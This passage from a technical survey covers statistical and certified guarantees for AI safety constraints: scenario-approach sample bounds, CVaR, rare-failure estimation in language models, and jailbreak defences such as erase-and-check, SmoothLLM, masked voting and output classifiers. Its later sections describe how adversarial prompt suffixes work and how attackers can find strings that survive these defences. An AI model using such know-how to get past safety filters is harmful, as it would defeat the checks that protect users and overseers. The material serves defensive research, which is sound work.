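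### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The size of the accuracy loss depends on which ordinarily trained model the robust model is compared with. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model is 1.1 points less accurate on ordinary images than the leaderboard's ordinarily trained network, but 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinarily trained model on record, which scores 99.50 percent. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made such comparisons for 186 robust models. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

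| Images and permitted change | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better measure of how much robust training reduces accuracy, but Bunzel had to approximate about half of the matches. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of robustness, because many of the robust models trained on extra data and would probably have lost more accuracy without it. The averages also include weak early models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 lose 5.9 points on average against the best ordinary model.

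Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is inherent. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case where it is. Each input has one reliable feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the correct class 95 percent of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each with random noise of standard deviation 1 around a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.87 percent of the time, but an adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse their means and reduce its accuracy to 0.13 percent. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack. In this case, no amount of data or training can make a classifier robust to the attack without losing about five points of accuracy.

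Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that real images are not like this. They found that any two CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by more than twice the permitted change in at least one pixel value, so the altered versions of one never overlap with those of the other. A classifier that gave every altered image the class of its nearest original would therefore be both accurate and robust on the whole dataset. On this view, accuracy is lost because training methods fail to find such a classifier. But the argument establishes only that one exists for the images in the dataset, not that a network could learn it and apply it to new ones.

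Later results partly support Yang and colleagues. RobustBench's entry for the 2018 method that made PGD training standard has an accuracy of 87.14 percent on ordinary images and 44.04 percent under attack. The current leader is better by 6.5 and 29.7 points, so the earlier model was far from any inherent limit. Another entry, which mixes a robust network with an ordinary one, reaches 95.23 percent on ordinary images and 68.06 percent under attack.

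However, the two goals conflict when the data, network and method are held fixed. Each increase in ρ in DALE raised accuracy under attack and lowered ordinary accuracy, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports the same pattern for a larger network. Much of the measured drop in ordinary accuracy reflects current data and methods, but nobody has shown that it can be eliminated on natural images.

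We can't reliably predict from these losses how much performance other safety constraints would sacrifice. To resist altered pixels, a classifier must ignore small details that often help it identify ordinary images. But the ACAS Xu rule forbids only advice that would be bad anyway, so a network that gives good advice already satisfies it.

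## What can be guaranteed by testing a finite sample of inputs?

Even when nobody can prove a policy safe on every input, random testing can show with high confidence that it violates the constraint on at most a small fraction of inputs from the distribution that supplied the tests. The number of tests needed depends on how small that fraction must be and on whether the developer also used the same tests to choose the policy.

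### The scenario approach

*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) studies how to choose a decision using a random sample of constraints. The designer draws N random inputs, called scenarios, and finds the best decision that satisfies the constraint on all N. Unlike the exchange method, this requires no search for the worst input.

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state the guarantee for a convex problem with d decision variables. If

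N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d),

then, with probability at least 1 − β, the solution violates the constraint on at most a fraction ε of all inputs, weighted by their probability. The confidence parameter β is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

With 10 decision variables, a violation rate of 1 percent and β at one in a million, the bound is 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,760 samples. Raising confidence by lowering β to one in a trillion adds only about 2,760 samples, because β appears inside a logarithm. Dividing the violation rate ε by ten, however, multiplies the number of samples by ten.

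The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the uncertainty set or the distribution over it. Campi and colleagues designed a noise-cancelling controller for a system whose four uncertain parameters form an irregular set. They drew 5,206 parameter values and solved an ordinary convex problem in three variables. With probability at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the controller keeps the noise below the computed level for at least 99 percent of the set.

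The number of decision variables, d, matters because in a convex problem at most d of the sampled inputs are "support" constraints, meaning that removing any one of them would change the solution. If we draw N + 1 inputs and set one aside at random, the solution for the other N can violate the constraint on that input only if it is a support constraint of the full collection. Removing any other constraint would leave the solution unchanged. Each input is equally likely to be set aside, and at most d of the N + 1 are support constraints, so the probability of a violation is at most d/(N + 1). For 10 variables and 4,760 samples, this is 0.21 percent. That figure is an average over possible sets of samples. The theorem's bound is higher, at 1 percent, because it also covers unlucky sets.

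Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the best possible bound of this kind. The probability that the violation rate exceeds ε is at most

Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from N. For some problems, this is the exact probability. With d = 10, ε = 1 percent and β = 10⁻⁵, it requires 2,942 samples, compared with 4,303 under the simpler formula.

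In the speed example, d is 1 and the exact bound is (1 − ε)^N. A sample of 1,375 roads therefore guarantees a violation rate of at most 1 percent with β at one in a million. The best speed for that sample, 10 divided by the u of its wettest road, is typically about 5.002. At that speed, the vehicle overshoots by about 4 millimetres on the wettest possible road.

The overshoot is that small only because the wettest roads are nearly alike. If one road in 10,000 were sheet ice with u = 20, the sample would miss the ice 87 percent of the time. In those cases, the vehicle would still drive at about 5 and need 100 metres to stop on the ice. The guarantee would still hold because, like a chance constraint, it limits the probability of violations but not their size. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* treats probability and size separately and derives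 an upper bound on the size.

### Policies with many parameters

For a policy with a billion parameters, the simple formula requires about 200 billion samples to guarantee a violation rate of at most 1 percent. Even with that many samples, the theorem would not apply to a neural network, because the problem is not convex.

*A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a guarantee for every decision within a class of limited complexity that satisfies the sampled constraints. The solver therefore does not have to find the best solution, which a computer usually cannot do for a non-convex problem.

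Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) proposed calculating the guarantee after solving the problem. It then depends on k, the number of sampled inputs that are enough to reproduce the solution, instead of the number of parameters. A simple version of the argument starts with any k of the N inputs and the decision they produce. If that decision violates the constraint on more than a fraction ε of inputs, it satisfies all the other N − k with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N − k). There are C(N, k) ways to choose the k inputs and N possible values of k below N. All these chances together add up to at most β if

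C(N, k)·(1 − ε)^(N − k) = β/N for every k.

Solving for ε gives the guaranteed violation rate. The table shows it for 10,000 samples and β at one in a million.

| Inputs that reproduce the solution | Guaranteed violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 30% |

*Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for convex problems, computes guarantees that depend on k in the same way. Finding k is the hardest step. In convex problems, the relevant inputs are often only those whose constraints hold with equality. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that other inputs can matter in non-convex problems. For example, an input may rule out a better solution far from the chosen one. Removing that input would change the answer, even though its constraint does not hold with equality at the chosen solution.

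In ordinary neural network training, nearly every example changes the weights a little, so k is close to N and the bound guarantees almost nothing. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes Pick-to-Learn, a method from that year designed to keep k small. Pick-to-Learn applies the exchange method to a random dataset. It repeatedly adds the example with the largest loss to a small training set and retrains on that set alone, until the model makes no errors on the remaining examples. If 100 of 10,000 examples are enough, the table gives a violation rate of at most 5.7 percent, however many weights the network has. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) adapts the method to active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which examples to label.

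### Testing a finished model

Testing a model on inputs that played no part in training gives a guarantee that does not depend on the model's size. A model that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this probability falls to 1 percent after about ln(100)/p ≈ 4.6/p tests. The table gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below a chosen level.

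| Failure rate | Tests needed | Failures per day at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 1 |

The exact scenario bound equals the probability that a model with failure rate ε fails at most d − 1 of N fresh tests. Using a sample to choose ten variables (d = 10) therefore weakens the evidence as much as seeing nine failures in a test of a finished model.

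The calculation also assumes that the developer tests once. If the model fails and the developer fixes it, the old test inputs become training data and the next test needs new ones. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a model passes by luck. Among 100 models whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, about one will pass a test at 99 percent confidence. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* analyses a procedure that alternates between choosing a decision from a modest sample and testing it on fresh inputs. Choosing from a smaller sample makes each attempt easier to solve but raises the expected number of attempts.

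### Why passing tests cannot rule out the worst case

To turn tests into a proof, a developer has to know how fast the constraint function g can change from one input to another. Suppose g changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If every input in U lies within a distance r of a tested input, and g is at most −L·r at every tested input, then g cannot be positive anywhere in U.

*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates the value of such a margin with a problem that has one constraint for every tangent to a circle. A solution that satisfies five sampled constraints violates 20 percent of the others, while solutions that satisfy the same five with a sufficient margin violate none.

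The difficulty is that the number of tests needed to cover U grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Suppose each variable ranges from 0 to 1, and distance means the largest difference in any one variable. Covering one variable's range to within 0.05 takes 10 evenly spaced values, so covering n variables takes 10ⁿ tests. The five readings of the aircraft collision-avoidance system need 100,000 tests, which is easy to run. Twenty readings would need 10²⁰, and the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph would need 10³⁰⁷².

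No cleverer choice of tests avoids this growth if L and the test results are all that the developer knows. Suppose some input lies further than r from every test. The function

g(x) = L·(distance from x to the nearest test) − L·r

equals −L·r at every test and never changes faster than L allows, yet it is positive at that input. The network verifiers in the previous section can do better because they use the weights as well as the outputs. With text, developers usually lack even a useful value of L, since one added word can reverse the meaning of a prompt.

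An attacker creates a further problem by choosing inputs that the test distribution almost never produces. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model give dangerous instructions. A developer who runs 4.6 million random tests has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing no failure. An attacker who finds the prompt can use it every time and share it with others, so the failure rate for these users is 100 percent.

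### Limits on the worst few percent

Between a limit on the average and a limit on every input, a developer can limit the average over the worst inputs. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of g over the fraction α of inputs on which g is largest. It can be calculated as

CVaR_α(g) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(0, g − t)]/α,

where the best t is the value that g exceeds with probability α. If g is convex in the decision, so is its CVaR.

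In the speed example, the wettest tenth of the roads have an average u of 1.95. Requiring a CVaR of at most zero at the 10 percent level therefore limits the speed to 10/1.95 = 5.13, compared with 5.26 under the chance constraint at the same level. A CVaR constraint is always at least as strict, because if g were positive on more than a tenth of inputs, its average over the worst tenth would be positive too. It also depends on the size of violations. If the wettest tenth of the roads were sheet ice, the CVaR constraint would lower the limit to 0.5, while the chance constraint would still allow 5.26.

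But good results can still offset bad ones within the worst tenth. For example, at a speed of 5.13, the vehicle overshoots by 26 centimetres on the wettest road. A very rare failure also has little effect, because a violation on one prompt in a billion adds only one ten-millionth of its size to the average over the worst 1 percent.

CVaR can also be read as protection against a change in the distribution, because it equals the highest average of g under any distribution that makes no input more than 1/α times as likely as before. A constraint that must hold under every distribution in a stated set is called "distributionally robust". If that set contains every distribution on U, the constraint is equivalent to the robust constraint, as with chance constraints.

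Other sets limit how far inputs may move on average, or how large the KL divergence from the original distribution may be. For example, if a model fails on one input in a million and the distribution may change by a KL divergence of up to 0.1, the failure rate can rise to about 1.2 percent, 12,000 times the original. A model that is safe under all such changes must therefore be much safer on the original distribution than a test of a few million inputs can show.

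*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) cites two methods from 2025 that limit the tail of an agent's cost distribution. Somayaji's method estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the agent's total cost during training, and Gao and colleagues' method constrains an extreme quantile of the cost. The 2026 paper instead aims to train an agent so that its results on a few tasks accurately forecast its worst result on many. Ordinary safety training may lower every risk score by the same factor, which leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast may still underestimate the worst case.

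### A framework with a chosen violation rate

*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that enforces a user-set limit on the probability of breaking a safety rule. An existing AI model proposes actions, and a second network predicts whether each one is safe. The system compares these predictions with a large set of labelled examples to estimate the probability that an action breaks the rule. It then picks the best action whose estimated risk is below the limit, or a safe default if there is none.

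The estimates could be too optimistic because the same labelled examples are used for training and evaluation. Kim and colleagues correct for this by overestimating the risk. They draw a ball around each example and assume, as in the covering argument, that the safety network's output changes only by a limited amount within it. They then treat the network's output for each example as the least favourable one possible within that ball. The guarantee holds only if the balls cover the true distribution well, which a developer cannot fully check without knowing that distribution.

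Their main experiment used a Safety Gym environment where a simulated robot must reach goals without entering hazardous areas. They collected five million safe and five million unsafe examples. The default action was to brake or stop. The robot entered a hazardous area 3 times in 10 million actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 times for the standard method with an adjustable multiplier at the same level of reward. If the actions were independent, 3 failures in 10 million would give 99 percent confidence in a rate below about one in a million. But a robot's successive actions are not independent, and the test used the same simulator that supplied the examples.

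A smaller experiment used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which wrote 16 candidate answers to each prompt. The default was a refusal. Violation rates stayed below the chosen thresholds, but a "violation" was an answer that the cost model of Dai and colleagues scored as harmful. The framework did better than one version of a simpler method, which rejects answers that a classifier marks as unsafe, and about as well as another version.

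Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much labelled data is needed. The expected number of examples needed to keep the rates of both missed dangers and false alarms below α is at most A·α^(−2n), where A is a constant and n is the number of input dimensions. Halving α multiplies this bound by 4ⁿ, which is about 1,000 for five dimensions and 10⁶⁰ for 100. The number actually needed may be far lower, but the theorem guarantees little for inputs with many dimensions, such as text or images. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attacks unlike anything in the data may threaten the guarantee, and suggest updating the data continually.

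### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Plain sampling with n tests gives little information about a failure much rarer than one in n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that plain sampling almost always finds no failures, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Language models have another source of rare failures because they choose their words at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. For each request, they took the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

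| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure such risks with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 20 percent of the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each occurrence then counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and the average over all samples is 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, the original model's rate.

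This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴. Rewording a request without any intent to attack the model could change the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by changing the model's weights instead of its activations. The method needs no examples of the failure, only a smooth score that guides training towards it. It was tested on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For one family of events rarer than 10⁻⁷, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling on average, counting the computation used for training. On GPT-2, an early small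 model, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95 percent of runs for the average event. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so much computation.

The main danger of importance sampling is that some failures may be rare under the altered model too. The samples will then probably miss them, and the estimate will be too low.

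Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied rare failures over random inputs, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if an input's score must pass nine successive levels, and one in ten of the inputs that reach each level passes it, the overall probability is 10⁻⁹. On small networks with one to four layers, importance sampling over inputs often found no failures and estimated the probability as zero. Another existing method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the overestimating method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, so an auditor concerned about catastrophes might prefer it.

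Developers can also forecast failures from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour. They found that −ln p for the riskiest prompt falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have p = 0.2 percent, and the riskiest of a million will have p = 6.5 percent.

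In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler statistical model were too low 72 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Their experiments extrapolate by a factor of at most about 1,000, whereas going from a thousand tests to a billion queries requires a factor of a million.

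### Open questions about the remaining cases

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes several questions about guarantees that hold in all but a fraction ε of cases. One example is a form of debate between AI systems, for which there is a theoretical result that the answers are honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases.

One question is how to keep the error rate at ε after deployment, when inputs differ from those in training. Continued training on new inputs can reduce this difference, but it limits only the average error, so individual errors can still occur. AISI asks whether similar techniques could work on candidate actions before the system carries one out. It also asks how a system could decline unsafe or uncertain cases while still letting its overseers learn as much as possible.

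Separate safeguards can limit what a system does in the remaining ε of cases. Suppose a payment agent makes a mistake on one request in a million, and separate software blocks any payment above 100 dollars. If the agent handles a billion requests a day, each for one payment, its mistakes cost at most 100,000 dollars a day on average. Without the block, the error rate would not limit the cost, because a mistaken payment could be any size.

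ε is irrelevant when an attacker can choose the inputs, and AISI warns that arguments about average behaviour then give little assurance. It asks whether theory can bound the worst harm in terms of the attacker's power, and whether a compression argument like the one behind Pick-to-Learn could bound the probability of remaining jailbreaks. A related question is how much extra data, or how large a change to the weights, would be needed to provably rule out an attack string that someone discovers after deployment.

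## Can the approach work for language models?

Nobody has proved that a capable language model obeys a broad rule, such as "do not help with serious harm", on every prompt. Existing proofs cover much smaller sets of prompts, and most concern a filter or a voting procedure around the model. In practice, the broadest protection also comes from filters, which developers can test but not certify.

### Four uncertainty sets

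Suppose a model must refuse a particular harmful request, however an attacker presents it. The developer has to decide which prompts count as versions of that request. The table compares four choices. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding.

| Uncertainty set | Finding the worst member | Certificate | Misuse outside the set |
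|---|---|---|---|
| The request with a few tokens added or changed | Automated search, which may miss it | Available for some filters and voting schemes | The same request in entirely new words |
| A ball around the request's embeddings | Gradient search, as for images | Out of reach for large models | Rewordings whose embeddings lie far away |
| All paraphrases of the request | People or other models propose rewordings | None, since no formula defines a paraphrase | New kinds of harmful request |
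| Every string that fits in the model's input | Sampling and deliberate attacks | Only for rules that software can check and enforce | A task split across several conversations |

Three of these sets consist of text and are finite, but they are too large to check one member at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

The set of paraphrases is closest to what a developer usually wants to cover, but it is the hardest to define. Using the set of all strings avoids having to define a paraphrase, but that set includes harmless prompts, so the constraint function has to distinguish requests the model should answer from those it should refuse.

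### Erasing added text

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a certificate for harmful requests with text added by an attacker. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To guard against added endings of up to 20 tokens, it runs the filter on the prompt as received, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these 21 texts as harmful.

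If an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a request, one of the 21 texts is the original. A filter that recognises the original therefore catches all 10¹⁰⁰ altered versions.

The certified detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. This rate was 92 percent on 520 requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100 percent on 120 test requests with a small classifier trained for the task. Without erase-and-check, the same classifier labelled every harmful request as safe when an automated attack could add 20 tokens.

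The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. The numbers below are for a prompt that is 100 tokens long when the system receives it.

| Added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20, at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20, in one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Up to 6, at any positions | about 1.3 billion |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests with the small classifier, allowing two added tokens at any positions took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and allowing six took 28 seconds.

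More checks also cause more needless refusals, because one false alarm is enough to reject a prompt. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000, independently each time, 21 checks would reject 2 percent of harmless prompts and 1,800 checks would reject 83 percent. Real errors are less independent, and training the classifier on partly erased harmless prompts helped. The classifier passed at least 98 percent of harmless prompts when checking for added endings or blocks.

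The certificate applies to the filter's decision about the prompt, not to the model's answer. It also requires the original request to stay unchanged, so a prompt in which an attacker has replaced even one word of the request is outside the uncertainty set. Harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise in their original form are also outside it.

### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing to text. Robey observed that automated attacks which add meaningless strings to a prompt often fail when a tenth of the characters in those strings are changed. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy and has the model answer all of them. It then checks whether the attack worked in each answer, takes the majority result and returns one of the answers with that result.

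If the attack fails on each copy with probability α, independently, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t)·αᵗ·(1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With α = 0.8 and ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4 percent of the time. But voting can also make failure more likely. With α = 0.4, the defence succeeds 37 percent of the time with ten copies and only about 3 percent with 100.

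To calculate α, Robey assumes that an attack fails whenever at least k characters of its added string change, and otherwise succeeds. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with seven billion parameters and found that it does not hold. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed. For one model and attack, they fitted the curve

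success rate = 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3 percent. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters have changed. For ε = 5 percent, the curve gives k = 6, and they conclude that ten copies are typically enough for a 95 percent chance of stopping the attack.

Their assumption is about a single attack string, but the curve averages over many strings. A 5 percent average could mean that every string survives 5 percent of random changes, in which case voting helps greatly. It could also mean that 5 percent of strings survive almost every change, and voting won't stop those strings however many copies the system makes. An attacker who can try many strings will look for the ones that survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt in this way during a query.

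Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a bound for any defence of this type. The defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

For ten copies and ε = 1 percent, the bound requires α to be at least 0.98, although the exact formula requires only about 0.78. The "guarantee" still depends on knowing α for the particular attack. Lin and colleagues relate α to the amount of disruption by assuming that it rises at some minimum rate, which they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change and does not ensure that it rises at all. Their own method repairs each altered copy before the model reads it, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. This is meant to reduce needless refusals, which they regard as a weakness of both SmoothLLM and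 erase-and-check.

SmoothLLM multiplies the computation per prompt by N, the number of altered copies it runs. In one of Robey's settings, with 20 copies and 5 percent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. The defence reduced the success of one automated attack to below 1 percent, but against two of the models tested it only halved the success of fluent, reworded requests, which do not rely on a string that stops working when a few characters change.

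### Hiding part of the prompt

Another kind of voting hides some of the tokens in each copy instead of changing characters. This allows a proof without assumptions about how attacks work, because a copy that hides all the attacker's tokens is identical to a copy of the original prompt. Let ρ be the probability that a random copy hides all of them. The attacker can then influence at most a share 1 − ρ of the copies. If the leading decision wins a share p_A of the copies of the original prompt and the other decision wins p_B, the leader survives the attack if

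p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ),

because the attacker can take up to 1 − ρ from one side and add it to the other.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives this inequality in its proof, but its theorem states a weaker condition, with 1 − 2ρ on the right. In the paper's preferred setting, each copy shows 70 percent of the tokens, so a single token from the attacker appears in 70 percent of the copies. If the model always obeys that token, the attacker decides the vote. The proof therefore cannot certify even one changed token in this setting, yet the paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

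For a guarantee to cover changes to any five tokens out of 100, each copy could show at most 12 tokens, and the model would have to recognise a harmful request from those 12 almost every time. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on partly hidden prompts to make this easier. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, where guessing would score 25 percent. Its accuracy still fell from 68 percent when it saw 90 percent of the tokens to 34 percent when it saw 10 percent.

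The defence may still be useful without a certificate. In the 70 percent setting, an automated attack succeeded on 1.2 percent of requests, compared with 84.2 percent on the undefended model.

### Training against shifted embeddings

Adversarial training on text takes a lot of computation because an attacker cannot change a token slightly and follow the gradient. Robey reports that a standard automated attack uses about 256,000 queries to produce one string to add to a prompt. Embeddings are continuous, so a developer can attack them with a few gradient steps, as with images.

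In each round of training, the developer first shifts the embeddings of a harmful request, within a small ball, in the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely. The developer then updates the weights so that the model refuses despite the shift, and also trains on ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues showed in 2024 that this made five small models more resistant to attacks that use actual text. The same year, Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to harmful requests. This method shifts the activations in the model's inner layers instead of the embeddings.

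These methods improve resistance to attacks but don't guarantee it. The gradient search may miss the worst shift, and replacing one word usually moves an embedding much further than the ball allows. Text attacks therefore lie mostly outside the set used in training, so the protection observed against them doesn't follow from satisfying the constraint. Even within the ball, certification is impractical because verifiers have trouble with tiny transformers.

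The ball also contains inputs that no user can type, and these can matter. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, searched for shifts that make an answer safer instead of more harmful. Their method adds random noise U to the prompt's embeddings X, has the model answer, and obtains a harm score Φ from a moderation service. It estimates the gradient by averaging

[Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)]/μ · U

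over several draws, where μ sets the size of the noise, and then moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers harm. On five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, this removed nearly all the answers that the service flagged, usually within two steps.

In every case, the shifted embeddings were still closest to those of the original tokens. A ball that contains only one readable prompt can therefore contain points that lead to a harmful answer and points that lead to a safe one. A constraint on the whole ball is stricter than a constraint on the text inside it. A developer may sacrifice usefulness to protect against inputs that only an attacker with direct access to the embeddings can create.

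### A safety budget for each answer

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) constrains the answers instead of describing a set of altered prompts. It requires the total harm in each answer to stay within a budget d with probability one, whereas Safe RLHF limits average harm.

The model writes one token at a time, and a cost model gives the token at step t a harm cost c_t of zero or more. The method starts with z₀ = d and keeps track of the remaining budget:

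z_(t+1) = z_t − c_t.

With a budget of 10, costs of 3, 4 and 2 leave 7, then 3, then 1. A next token with a cost of 2 would exceed the budget, so the model has to choose a different one. The method adds the remaining budget, z_t, to the state so that the choice of the next token can depend on it as well as on the text so far. The full version also discounts later costs, which this example leaves out.

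Keeping the budget from going negative enforces one constraint for every step:

c₀ + c₁ + … + c_t ≤ d for t = 0, 1, 2, …

These constraints are indexed by the step in the answer, not by the prompt, so there are infinitely many of them if answers can be any length. Because costs are never negative, a total that exceeds the limit stays above it, which makes the constraints equivalent to the single limit on the total. If costs could be negative, harmless text at the end of an answer could offset dangerous instructions at the beginning.

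Ji and colleagues then turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. They give an answer its ordinary penalty for unhelpfulness while some budget remains, and an infinite penalty once the budget runs out. Any positive probability of running out would make the expected penalty infinite, so if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it stays within budget with probability one.

In practice, a large finite penalty n replaces the infinite one. If task costs lie between 0 and B and the prompt has some safe answer, such as a refusal, the best policy's expected cost is at most B. If that policy exceeds the budget with probability p, its expected cost is at least p·n, so p is at most B/n. With n = 1,000·B, at most one answer in 1,000 exceeds the budget. The method solves this problem separately for each prompt, so the bound is as strong for rare prompts as for common ones, whereas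 a penalty on average harm over all prompts gives a weaker bound for rare ones.

The theorem assumes the best policy, which the actual system, InferenceGuard, can only approximate. The system repeatedly generates several possible continuations, discards those that have exceeded the safety limit or that a small network predicts will exceed it, and keeps the most promising of the rest. If it finds no safe continuation, it tries again with different tokens. The language model's weights stay the same.

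Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on a standard set of 3,400 safety prompts with a budget of 10. The share of answers that stayed within budget was 91.04 percent with Alpaca-7B and 100 percent with Beaver-7B, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. A finite search can fall short of the theorem, as it did with Alpaca, because the model may not generate a safe continuation for the search to find. For Beaver, 3,400 successes give 99 percent confidence that the failure rate on similar prompts is below 0.14 percent.

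The same cost model guided the search and judged the results. If it wrongly scores an answer as harmless, that answer counts as safe in both the search and the evaluation, so "almost surely safe" means almost surely within budget as scored by a learned model. Searching for answers with low scores may even favour answers whose harm the model misses. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks to future work.

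### Filtering the output

A filter that measured harm perfectly could enforce a constraint on every string, whatever the model did, by replacing each forbidden answer with a refusal. Ordinary software can be that filter for some rules, such as the ban on deleting a database, but a filter for harmful advice is itself a trained network and makes mistakes.

The best-documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025. A language model generated their training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any point. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary user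 traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7 percent.

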